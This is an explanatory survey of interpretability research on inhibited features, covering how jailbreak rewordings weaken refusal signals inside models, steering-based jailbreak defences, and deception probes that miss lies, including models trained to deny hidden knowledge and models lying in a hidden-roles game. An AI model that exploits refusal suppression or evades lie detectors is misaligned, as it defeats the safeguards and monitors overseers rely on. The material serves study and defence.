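Copy suppression also distorts ablation experiments. Suppose a copying head adds 5 to a word's score and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the copying head also removes the suppression, so the score falls from 3 to 0 and the copying head appears to contribute 3 instead of 5. In the task with two names, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Later heads compensated for some of the damage, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that compensation.

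### Finding a silent latent with a second prompt

A second prompt on which the latent is active solves part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" circuit by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts and examining latents that were active on at least one of them. This narrows the search from tens of millions of inactive latents to those that the matched prompt activates.

The comparison can also identify the inhibitor. In the bank example, the target's pre-activation falls from 4 to 1 between the two prompts. The edges from "loan" and "customer" are unchanged, so the edge from "river", which goes from −1 to −4, accounts for the whole drop. In a real model, attention may also differ between the prompts, so an edge can change even if its source latent is equally strong in both.

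The scores that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use for tracing circuits show the same advantage. They work with a model's own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder. With matched prompts, a neuron's score is

(activation on this prompt − activation on the matched prompt) × effect on the output per unit of activation.

Without a matched prompt, the score uses the activation itself instead of the difference in activation between the two prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on this prompt and 4 on the matched one, and each unit of activation raises the output by 0.5. The paired score is (0 − 4) × 0.5 = −2, which correctly reflects that the neuron's inactivity lowered the output. The unpaired score is 0 × 0.5 = 0.

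A matched prompt helps only if it lifts the inhibition, because a latent that is inhibited on both prompts is missing from both graphs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active latents and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would work on the second bank prompt, because ablating "river" raises the target's pre-activation from 1 to 5.

Ablating one latent at a time would fail to reveal inhibition if two latents inhibited the same target. For example, if the target receives inputs of +5, −4 and −4, its pre-activation is −3, and ablating either inhibitor raises it only to 1, still below the threshold of 2. In a dictionary of millions of latents, an ablation would probably also push many irrelevant latents over their thresholds because of cross-talk.

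### A suppressed tendency to call tools

Matched prompts can also help trace the inhibition of a tendency rather than of a particular latent. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a model calls a software tool or replies in text, in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and built 500 pairs of long prompts that differed in one verb. For example, "Save the function body in solve.py" led to a tool call, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" led to a text reply.

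A difference-in-means direction points from the analysis prompts ("explore", "discuss") to the execution prompts ("save", "write"). Adding it at layer 24 made the model call the tool on every analysis prompt in the test set, and subtracting it stopped every call on the execution prompts.

In the full prompt, the model tends to call the tool unless an analysis verb suppresses that tendency, so the direction is not simply a signal to call the tool produced by words like "save". The average probability of a call was 85% with neutral verbs such as "handle", compared with 0.4% for analysis verbs. The tendency to call the tool comes from the part of the prompt that sets out the format of a tool call. When the researchers kept only that part of the instructions, the model nearly always called the tool, even after an analysis verb, and it almost never did when they removed that part. The tool descriptions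 make the model more sensitive to the verb.

Gong and colleagues used transcoders for layers 20 to 23 to find the latents responsible. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1 on an execution prompt and 4 on the matching analysis prompt, and each unit of strength adds −2 along the tool-call direction. The latent contributes −2 on the execution prompt and −8 on the analysis prompt. Subtracting the second from the first gives +6, so the latent helps create the tool-call direction even though it never promotes a call. Part of the apparent signal on execution prompts is therefore weaker suppression.

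Across the four layers, latents that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much in total as those more active on execution prompts. One of them had a dictionary direction that pointed strongly towards words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

To test whether these latents suppress tool calls, the researchers removed the outputs of the five strongest suppressors, out of 655,360 transcoder latents in these layers. The share of 200 analysis prompts that led to a tool call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead removed the outputs of random suppressors from the same layers, the share was 2.5%.

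The control makes it unlikely that the calls came from general damage to the model. But the removal moved the activation only about 9% of the way towards its state on execution prompts, and about three-quarters of the analysis prompts still got a text reply. Much of the suppression must therefore come from other latents or from attention. The same imbalance towards suppression appeared in all seven models tested, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3.

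This inhibition was easier to find than a silenced "can't answer" latent for three reasons. The suppressors were active, so they showed up in a positive-only transcoder. They suppressed a position along a direction, which has no threshold below which it reads as zero. And the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, because the model starts every tool call with the same special token.

The study included only pairs in which the two verbs produced the intended behaviours, so ordinary requests may be less clear-cut. Whether a verb counts as an "analysis verb" also depends on the tool available. Requests to "review" something led to a tool call 4% of the time when the tool wrote files, but every time when it submitted reviews.

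## Can a suppressed refusal be detected?

Refusal is a good test case for detecting inhibition because, as with tool calls, researchers know which behaviour to look for and have identified a direction for it in the model's activations. A jailbreak is a rewording that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If jailbreaks work partly by inhibiting refusal, the warning sign is a refusal signal that stays low when it should be high. Several studies have found such weakened signals by comparing prompts afterwards, but detecting one while the model is running is harder.

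### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. They also found that some jailbreaks keep the direction from spreading through the model. A single direction is probably a simplification, since Chua, Wu and colleagues point out in *HARC* (2026) that later work found several refusal directions.

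A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. They also report cases where a model judges a request harmless but refuses it anyway.

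A claim that refusal is missing needs a reason to expect refusal, and the harm direction could provide one. A low refusal reading is normal for a soup recipe, but alongside a high harm reading it suggests that something has gone wrong. This works only if the harm reading stays high when a harmful request is reworded.

### Refusal latents weaken when a rewording works

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues looked for the latents behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the 10 latents most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then used a fast approximation to patching to find those with the most influence on the first word of the answer. They called the latents that mattered for all seven categories of harm they tested "refusal" latents (seven in Gemma and 10 in Llama),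 and those that mattered for only some categories "harm" latents.

The harm latents strengthen the refusal latents. When Yeo and colleagues set the harm latents to minus three times their usual strength, the refusal latents fell by about half in both models. Doing the same to random latents reduced the refusal latents by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. These latents are never negative in normal operation, so the experiment shows that the influence exists but probably exaggerates its size.

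For jailbreaks, they used a public collection of reworded harmful requests and had GPT-4o restate each one plainly. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version, and measured how much weaker the latents were on the reworded version:

| Fall from plain to reworded | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal latents, model complied | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal latents, model still refused | 18% | 10% |
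| Harm latents, model complied | 49% | 10% |
| Harm latents, model still refused | 30% | 5% |

The rewordings that failed are a valuable control because they show how much the latents fall when the wording changes but the model still refuses. Yeo and colleagues call the larger falls suppression, but a latent also falls when it gets less input. In Gemma, the harm latents fell by half, so the refusal latents may have lost much of their input. That explanation fits Llama less well, since its harm latents barely changed.

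They also trained classifiers on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on reworded requests that the model had complied with. To test whether the classifiers could detect the missing refusal signal, they counted "harmless" as the correct label for these requests. A classifier that used only the refusal latents labeled 85% of them harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for one that used the whole activation.

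The classifier with the higher scores would be the worse safety filter, because it would let most of the jailbreaks through. The disagreement between the two classifiers looks more useful. In Llama, the classifier trained on the whole activation seems to recognize 97% of the jailbreaks as harmful, while the refusal latents mostly look as they do on harmless requests. But a classifier trained on random latents in Llama also labeled 99% of the jailbreaks harmful, and the test contained no harmless requests. The whole-activation and random-latent classifiers may both have been labeling nearly everything harmful, so the comparison should be repeated with harmless requests included.

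### Signed readings of harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, reading harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the formatting tokens that follow it. In Llama, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers, so one can change without the other there.

At layer 27, plainly worded harmful requests gave high readings on both directions. The researchers compared these with successful jailbreaks of three kinds, and each kind had a different pattern:

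- One kind left the harm reading high and lowered the refusal reading.
- Another drove the harm reading below zero while the refusal reading stayed high.
- Another lowered both, so that the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Only the first pattern is a suppressed refusal in the simple sense, and a monitor that compared the model's representations of harm and refusal could catch it. The second shows that a model can comply even though its refusal direction is active. In the third, such a monitor would have nothing to compare.

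A positive-only latent for harm could not show these negative harm readings. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model takes the rewordings for educational or safety-minded text and so represents them as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. However, they built the harm direction from a collection of harmful requests and a collection of everyday conversations, which probably also differ in length and style, so a negative reading could partly reflect the style of the rewording. They also describe Qwen's results inconsistently, reporting moderate to high readings on both directions for these prompts in one place and a negative harm reading in both models in another.

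The signals return once the model starts answering. Chua and colleagues built a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. Answers to the first two kinds of jailbreak scored as high on these directions as other harmful answers, and answers to the third kind scored moderately. They conclude that the model detects the harmful content it is writing, but too late to stop. Some recovery is unsurprising, since they defined the new harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones and took each reading at the token where it peaked. The result is still useful for monitoring, because the answer contains evidence that the prompt lacked.

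They then fine-tuned the models so that the harm and refusal signals become active together. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. It fell least for the kind that lowers both signals, from 35% to 29% in Llama, because the training can only strengthen a signal that is already there.

### A score for suppressed latents

None of these measurements can tell an inhibited latent from one that lost its input. Swain and Dutta tried to measure inhibition directly in October 2026, using transcoders for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their score for a latent multiplies three quantities:

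score = standardised drive × standardised suppression × dependence

- Drive is how far the residual stream, averaged over the prompt, extends along the latent's encoder direction.
- Suppression is the total inhibition from other active latents. Each one contributes its average strength times the size of its negative attribution edge into the latent.
- Dependence is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the latent to zero, counting only prompts on which it is active.

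They average drive and suppression over all the requests a model refused. They then express each average as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for the model's validated latents (those with a dependence above zero). The top latent in Qwen3 8B was 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on drive and 1.20 on suppression, and its dependence was 0.499, so its score is 1.42 × 1.20 × 0.499 = 0.85.

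The transcoders for Qwen3 8B have about 5.9 million latents, and testing each one by ablation would take far too long, so Swain and Dutta first looked for latents that were active more often and more strongly on refused requests than on benign prompts. They ranked these by how consistent the difference was, kept the top 50 in each model, and ablated them one at a time on up to 100 refused requests each. A language model judged whether each new answer complied with the request.

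| Model | Type | Validated, of 50 | Highest dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | base | 47 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | chat | 42 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | chat | 39 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | chat | 50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | base | 50 | 0.73 |

Between 78% and 100% of the candidates passed. When Swain and Dutta repeated the search on three of the models with a different set of harmful requests, most of the validated latents were ones they had already found.

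### What happens to these latents in a jailbreak

Swain and Dutta tested ten latents in each of the three chat models. For each latent, they took refused requests on which it was most active and reworded them until the model complied. In Qwen3 8B, suppression of the two highest-scoring latents more than tripled, and their activations fell by 60% and 55%. In Qwen3 1.7B, suppression of the highest-scoring latent quadrupled and its activation fell by 80%. In Gemma 3 4B, suppression of the highest-scoring latent they tested rose 2.3-fold and its activation fell by 33%.

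Over all 30 latents, activation and suppression moved in opposite directions in 27 cases:

| | Suppression rose | Suppression fell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation fell | 19 | 1 |
| Activation rose | 2 | 8 |

This is a strong association, but the set-up favours a fall in activation, because almost any rewording of the prompts on which a latent is most active will tend to make it less active. Yeo and colleagues dealt with this by including rewordings that failed, whereas Swain and Dutta report only the successful ones. Swain and Dutta also don't report how drive changed, so a latent could have lost input and gained inhibition at the same time.

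In Gemma 2 2B, rising suppression did not always lower a latent's activation. Suppression rose at least threefold for all ten latents tested, but only three lost activation, and three others gained between 89% and 1,762%. Swain and Dutta attribute the gains to the longer prompts and to the base model continuing text instead of following instructions. This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that their suppression measure can rise just because a prompt activates more latents. The measure adds up only negative influences, and positive ones may have risen too.

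Their best causal evidence comes from leaving the prompt alone and multiplying the strengths of a latent's suppressors:

| Change | Latent's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active latents × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The eightfold increase is larger than the changes observed in the chat models' jailbreaks, so the fourfold row is more realistic. The suppressors may also affect the answer by other routes, for example by inhibiting several refusal latents at once. Amplifying the suppressors while holding the latent at its original strength would test this. If the model then refused again, the suppressors would have to be acting through that latent.

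### Does the score measure suppression?

The drive term has a basic problem. The residual stream is a sum that already contains whatever the suppressors wrote to it, so reading it along the encoder direction gives the input *after* inhibition. Here are three latents with invented numbers:

| Latent | Positive input | Inhibition | Measured drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly inhibited | +5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
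| Weakly driven | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fully inhibited | +5 | −8 | −3 |

Swain and Dutta count a latent as suppressed only if its measured drive is positive and its suppressors are active. The fully inhibited latent fails this test, although it is the clearest case of suppression in the table. The other two latents have the same drive, so only the suppression term can distinguish them.

Adding the inhibition back would give the right answer here, since 1.5 + 3.5 = 5, but in a real model the two terms are not on a common scale. Suppression is calculated from fixed weights and from strengths averaged over the whole prompt, so it does not account for whether attention carries a suppressor's output to the token where the latent reads it. Swain and Dutta acknowledge that their edges come from fixed weights and that they checked them with interventions only for the latents they tested.

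Standardising causes another problem when drive and suppression are both below average, because their negative values multiply to a positive score. The latent in Gemma 3 4B whose activation fell by 33% is one such case, with a score of −0.72 × −0.68 × 0.72 = 0.35. Swain and Dutta justify using the product because it is large only when all three inputs are large. They note that two below-average inputs can also give a positive score, but they don't explain why such a latent should count as suppressed.

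The claim that jailbreaks suppress the highest-scoring latents most is fully tested only in Qwen3 8B. In Gemma 3 4B, the comparison of reworded prompts leaves out the four highest-scoring latents, including one at 9.80. In Qwen3 1.7B, it leaves out those ranked second, third and fourth.

The method ranks only latents that are active on at least ten refused requests, so a latent that is always silent can never be included. In Qwen3 8B, 3,015 of the 35,831 latents that were active on any prompt met this threshold. Millions more were active on no prompt and so were never considered. Swain and Dutta reply, correctly, that drive and suppression are defined even on prompts where the latent is silent. The method can therefore study a latent that is active on plain requests and silent on reworded ones, but it cannot discover one that is suppressed on both.

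The threshold for validation is low, since a latent passes if removing it changes just one of up to 100 answers. Many latents far exceeded it, and all 47 in Gemma 2 2B had a dependence of at least 0.2. But the same figure is missing for random latents, so it is unclear how often removing an arbitrary active latent changes an answer that a judge had labeled a refusal.

That matters most for the two base models, which weren't trained to refuse. Swain and Dutta describe Gemma 2 2B as refusing "by deflection or echo". In several of their published examples, the model continues the request as if it were a news story both before and after the ablation, without refusing or helping either time. Three language-model judges agreed on at least 93.6% of the labels for compliance, but their agreement doesn't show that a rambling continuation is a refusal. The examples from Qwen3 8B are much more convincing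 because the model clearly refuses before the ablation and gives a harmful answer after it.

Undoing the suppression rarely restored refusal. Swain and Dutta reset latents in Gemma 2 2B, one at a time, to their strengths on the plain request, and the model refused again in 27 of 182 cases (15%). Turning the suppressors down raised a latent's activation but did not reliably restore refusal either. They infer that refusal depends on many latents together, so restoring one isn't enough even though removing one can break refusal. This inference is reasonable and fits the finding that adding the whole refusal direction produces refusals. Restoring many suppressed latents at once would test it.

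In Qwen3 8B, the highest-scoring latents write away from the refusal direction. Removing such a latent should, if anything, make refusal more likely, but the model complied instead. Swain and Dutta present this as an advantage of their score, because it finds latents that a search along the refusal direction would miss, but they don't explain how these latents support refusal.

### Telling benign prompts from harmful ones

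Swain and Dutta also used the three terms for their 50 candidates as inputs to a linear probe that separates benign prompts from refused harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for each input, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Input | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the score | 0.788 | 0.719 |
| Strengths of all recorded active latents | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| Refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |

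The strengths of the same 50 latents reached only 0.657 in Gemma, so the improvement doesn't come from choosing good latents, and it may not come from measuring suppression either. The probe gave drive the most weight, 0.255 on average, compared with 0.147 for suppression. Drive is close to an average pre-activation, so it keeps the below-threshold and negative values that a latent's strength discards. A probe given drive alone would show how much suppression adds, but Swain and Dutta only report a test without dependence. Removing dependence made no difference, as expected, since its value is the same for every prompt.

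The baselines are weak as well. Two of them do worse than guessing in Qwen, and the experiment doesn't include a probe trained on the full residual stream. Most importantly, the harmful prompts in this test are ones the model refused. A detector for suppressed refusals has to pick out harmful prompts that the model complied with, and the experiment doesn't include any.

### One missing refusal, seen three ways

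The choice of method determines how much of the cause is visible. Suppose a refusal latent has a threshold of 2 and receives these inputs:

| Prompt | Positive input | Inhibition | Pre-activation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, refused | +8 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reworded, more inhibition | +8 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| Reworded, less input | +3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup recipe | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

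A positive-only latent is zero on the last three prompts. A signed reading along the latent's direction is 1 on all three, which shows how weak the signal is but not why it is weak. Adding a reading for harm could separate the soup recipe from the reworded requests, unless the rewording has lowered that reading too.

Comparing a reworded request with its plain version shows a drop of 5 in both cases. A researcher has to split the drop into contributions to see that it comes from inhibition in the first case and lost input in the second. The matched comparison is therefore the most informative of the three methods, but it needs a plain version of the request, which someone attempting a jailbreak won't supply.

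A monitor could have another model restate each request plainly, as Yeo and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But the two models they studied refused only 38% and 42% of the restated requests, so more than half the time the monitor would have had no refusal to compare with. When a model does refuse the plain version, the monitor can use that refusal as a warning without examining latents.

### From comparison to live defence

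Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used matched comparisons to build a working defence against jailbreaks. They took 2,020 pairs of prompts in which the reworded version still contained the original request word for word. They then compared SAE latents on those shared words and used a statistical test to find the ones that changed consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 25 latents were all weaker in the reworded prompts, and only six were active there.

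The test could equally have found latents that jailbreaks activate, so this is independent evidence that jailbreaks weaken existing signals. It doesn't show that the model inhibits those signals. Llama's SAE was a TopK SAE, in which a latent can drop to zero because others are stronger. The request also comes later in the reworded prompt, and some latents may respond to position. Many of the 25 latents have labels with no obvious link to harm, such as music artists or health-conscious drinks, so a person reading a list of missing latents would have been unlikely to suspect a jailbreak.

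At run time, the defence adds back the average loss on the chosen latents. Let Δ be that loss, restricted to those latents, and α a multiplier. With the SAE's reconstruction error *e* included, an activation is *h* = *Df* + *b*′ + *e*. Adding αΔ to the strengths gives

*D*(*f* + αΔ) + *b*′ + *e* = *h* + α*D*Δ

The defence no longer depends on the strengths *f*, so it adds the same fixed vector to every activation, whether or not the prompt is a jailbreak, and doesn't need to run the SAE. It is steering based on suppression that the researchers detected in advance, and it doesn't detect anything while the model runs.

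Because it changes every answer, it has a cost. Assogba and colleagues scored safety from 0 to 100 on reworded harmful requests. They also tracked general knowledge, instruction following and fluency, and chose settings that kept the loss on each within a limit. For comparison, they tested a commercial moderation tool that reads the prompt and never looks inside the model:

| Model | No defence | Steering, losses up to 10 points | Steering, no limit | Moderation tool |
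|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 99.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 98.9 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 99.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 99.2 | 78.9 |

The near-perfect scores in the fourth column mean little because fluency fell from about 100 to 20 or less. At the 10-point limit, steering with SAE latents was safer than steering with an ordinary difference-in-means direction in all four models, though by less than half a point in Gemma 2 9B. The moderation tool did better than both, but this comparison leaves out any harmless prompts the tool would block by mistake.

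Against jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers, models without a defense scored 17 to 22 on safety. Steering raised the scores to between 25 and 36 when losses were limited to 10 points, and the moderation tool raised them to between 36 and 39. When losses of up to 25 points were allowed, steering scored higher than the tool in three of the four models. Assogba and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary.

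One existing live detector uses the model's activations to detect the presence of harm rather than the absence of refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the model's own representation of harm to flag unsafe prompts, and report that this matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that job, across different kinds of jailbreak. The detector would probably miss the rewordings that lowered or reversed the harm signal in Chua and colleagues' measurements. Also measuring the signal at the first tokens of the answer could catch some of these, because it had at least partly returned by then.

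## Can an inhibited honesty feature or an omitted fact be detected?

A monitor can compare a low refusal reading with a reading for harm. To detect an omitted fact, it would similarly have to compare evidence that the model represents the fact with an answer that leaves it out. This mismatch would not prove dishonesty, since an answer may omit a fact for brevity, so researchers have also looked for a direct reading of honesty.

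### One missing side effect, three possible causes

Suppose someone who wears soft contact lenses asks an adviser model what to expect from rifampicin, an antibiotic. The answer covers nausea and the importance of finishing the course. It doesn't mention that rifampicin turns tears orange and can permanently stain soft lenses.

For this user the fact clearly belonged in the answer, but the silence could have any of three causes. The model may never have learned the fact, it may have learned the fact and failed to retrieve it on this prompt, or it may have retrieved the fact and withheld it. Here is what each cause predicts:

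| Test | Doesn't know | Fails to retrieve | Withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about lenses | Guesses | Answers correctly | Answers correctly or denies it |
| Probe for staining | Low | Low | High |
| SAE latent for staining | Zero | Zero | Active, if the dictionary has one |
| Patch from a run that retrieved the fact | No such run exists | Answer mentions staining | Little change |

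The patch copies the activation at "rifampicin" from a prompt on which the model recalled the fact unaided. A prompt that stated the fact would invalidate the test, because the patch could supply the fact to a model that never learned it. The probe also needs a control, since the user's mention of lenses may raise its reading. A good control is the same question about a drug that doesn't stain lenses.

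These predictions follow from the definitions. No published experiment seems to have run all four tests on the same omission.

### A signed direction for honesty

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is used to look for honesty by giving a model opposite instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) shows a typical pair of prompts. One tells the model to provide accurate information and the other tells it to provide false information, but both continue with the same sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Any difference between the activations on that sentence must come from the instruction. Many such pairs give a direction with honesty at one end and deception at the other.

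On this direction, low honesty and high deception give the same reading, and later work usually reverses the sign and calls the result a deception probe. Suppose the reading is the strength of an honesty feature minus the strength of a deception feature, and an honest answer has strengths of 4 and 0. The reading drops from 4 to 1 if something inhibits the honesty feature and its strength falls to 1, or if the honesty feature stays at 4 and the deception feature rises to 3. So the direction could detect every lie and still not show that anything had inhibited the honesty feature.

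### Deception probes and their false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe trained on such contrasting instructions caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the control answers, even though the probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. When they set the threshold from each answer's average instead, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

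Cooney and colleagues then fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One assumes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Like the adviser in the withholding case, it has information that it doesn't disclose.

The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

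| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the models' written reasoning did better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and this selection favoured the model that read it.

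The first probe collapsed partly because a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated lies from honest answers. Its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the collapse either, because this probe was still at chance when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that case.

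### A true "I do not know" and a false one

Researchers can compare ignorance and withholding directly by studying models' denials of knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by four open models. In the hardest part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know the answer.

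For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. A rule that flags every denial, without looking inside the model, therefore has an AUC of 0.916. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well at the model's middle layer, with an AUC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. At an earlier layer, its AUC was 0.109, so it mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

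Al Zami and colleagues also built difference-in-means directions by contrasting role-played deceptive characters with honest ones. One direction, based on characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. It responded to the wording of a denial, much as some truth probes respond to a claim regardless of whether it contains a "not".

One comparison held the wording fixed by using only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. None of the three main role-play directions did better here than the best random directions.

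A different direction did somewhat better. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers inserted the same denials after every question and took the difference-in-means direction from the unanswerable questions to the answerable ones. Since the replies were the same, this "knowledge direction" could not be picking up their wording. The table shows its AUC on matching denials, next to the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded:

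| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to support a conclusion. The random directions probably score so high because the lies and the honest denials are answers to different questions, so a direction that responds to subject matter can partly separate them. Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects their knowledge direction. On models that conceal the user's gender, it narrowly beat the random directions in Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but scored below them in Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

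There is moderate evidence that a model's activations during a denial reflect whether it knows the answer, but this doesn't yet provide a usable detector. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of each data set's own honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

All these methods also read the activations on the words of a false reply. The adviser never wrote "I know of no effect on contact lenses", so its answer contains no false sentence whose activations they could read.

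### Latents labelled "deception"

SAE latents often have labels that include words like "deception", so one test is whether those latents are active when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game of hidden roles. A made-up transcript casts the model as the secret fascist leader, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

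The researchers then checked labelled latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma models. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. But the game is about secret roles, so it might be just as active when a model tells the truth.

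Turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying. Changing latents about bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering method worked. However, turning down a latent that was already inactive is a weak test.

In a second experiment, a model acted as a stock trader with inside information. Unlabelled SAE activations separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations as a whole contain useful information. But the latents that differed most included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They may only distinguish making a trade, which is not a lie, from declining one.

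In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) make a more controlled comparison. They trained two linear probes without labels, one on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and the other on all its SAE latents. On lies about the model's own properties, such as whether it is human, both probes had an AUC of 0.67. On the other three kinds of lie tested, both were near or below 0.5, which is chance. The SAE thus lost little of the information the probe could use, but the probe detected lies poorly even from the raw activations.

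### Inhibition, irrelevance or a poor label

A silent deception latent or a low honesty reading could mean that something inhibited a feature, but two simpler explanations come first.

The label may be wrong. A latent labelled "deception" may respond to stories and news reports *about* deception, which the model can process without deceiving anyone. This is probably the best explanation for why such latents were inactive in the hidden-roles game, and it is also consistent with the failure to control lying by steering them.

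The concept may also be irrelevant to what the model is doing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a fictional setting. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They also show that a prompt can change what a model appears to believe, in which case its false statement is sincere. In any of these cases, a detector may be right not to fire, and the researcher's label of "deceptive" may be wrong.

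Inhibition is harder to show. As with refusal, a researcher would have to compare a lie with a matched honest answer and trace any drop in a latent's activation to inhibitory contributions. Swain and Dutta also strengthened the inhibitors of refusal latents on unchanged prompts, but nobody seems to have published a similar test for honesty.

### Models trained to keep a secret

An omitted fact is easier to study than honesty in general because researchers can plant the fact themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

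- The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says it.
- The second, also based on Gemma 2 9B, tailors its advice to the user's gender, which it learned only through training.
- The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, obeys an instruction hidden in its prompt in a simple code called Base64.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from one of several tools. The internal tools were the logit lens, a comparison of activations with the model's vectors for individual words, and an SAE. For the SAE, the researchers ranked latents by

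average strength × log(1/share of tokens on which the latent is active).

With natural logarithms, a latent of strength 4 that is active on one token in 10 scores 4 × 2.3 = 9.2. A latent of strength 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 2 × 9.2 = 18.4, so the rarer latent ranks higher even though it is weaker.

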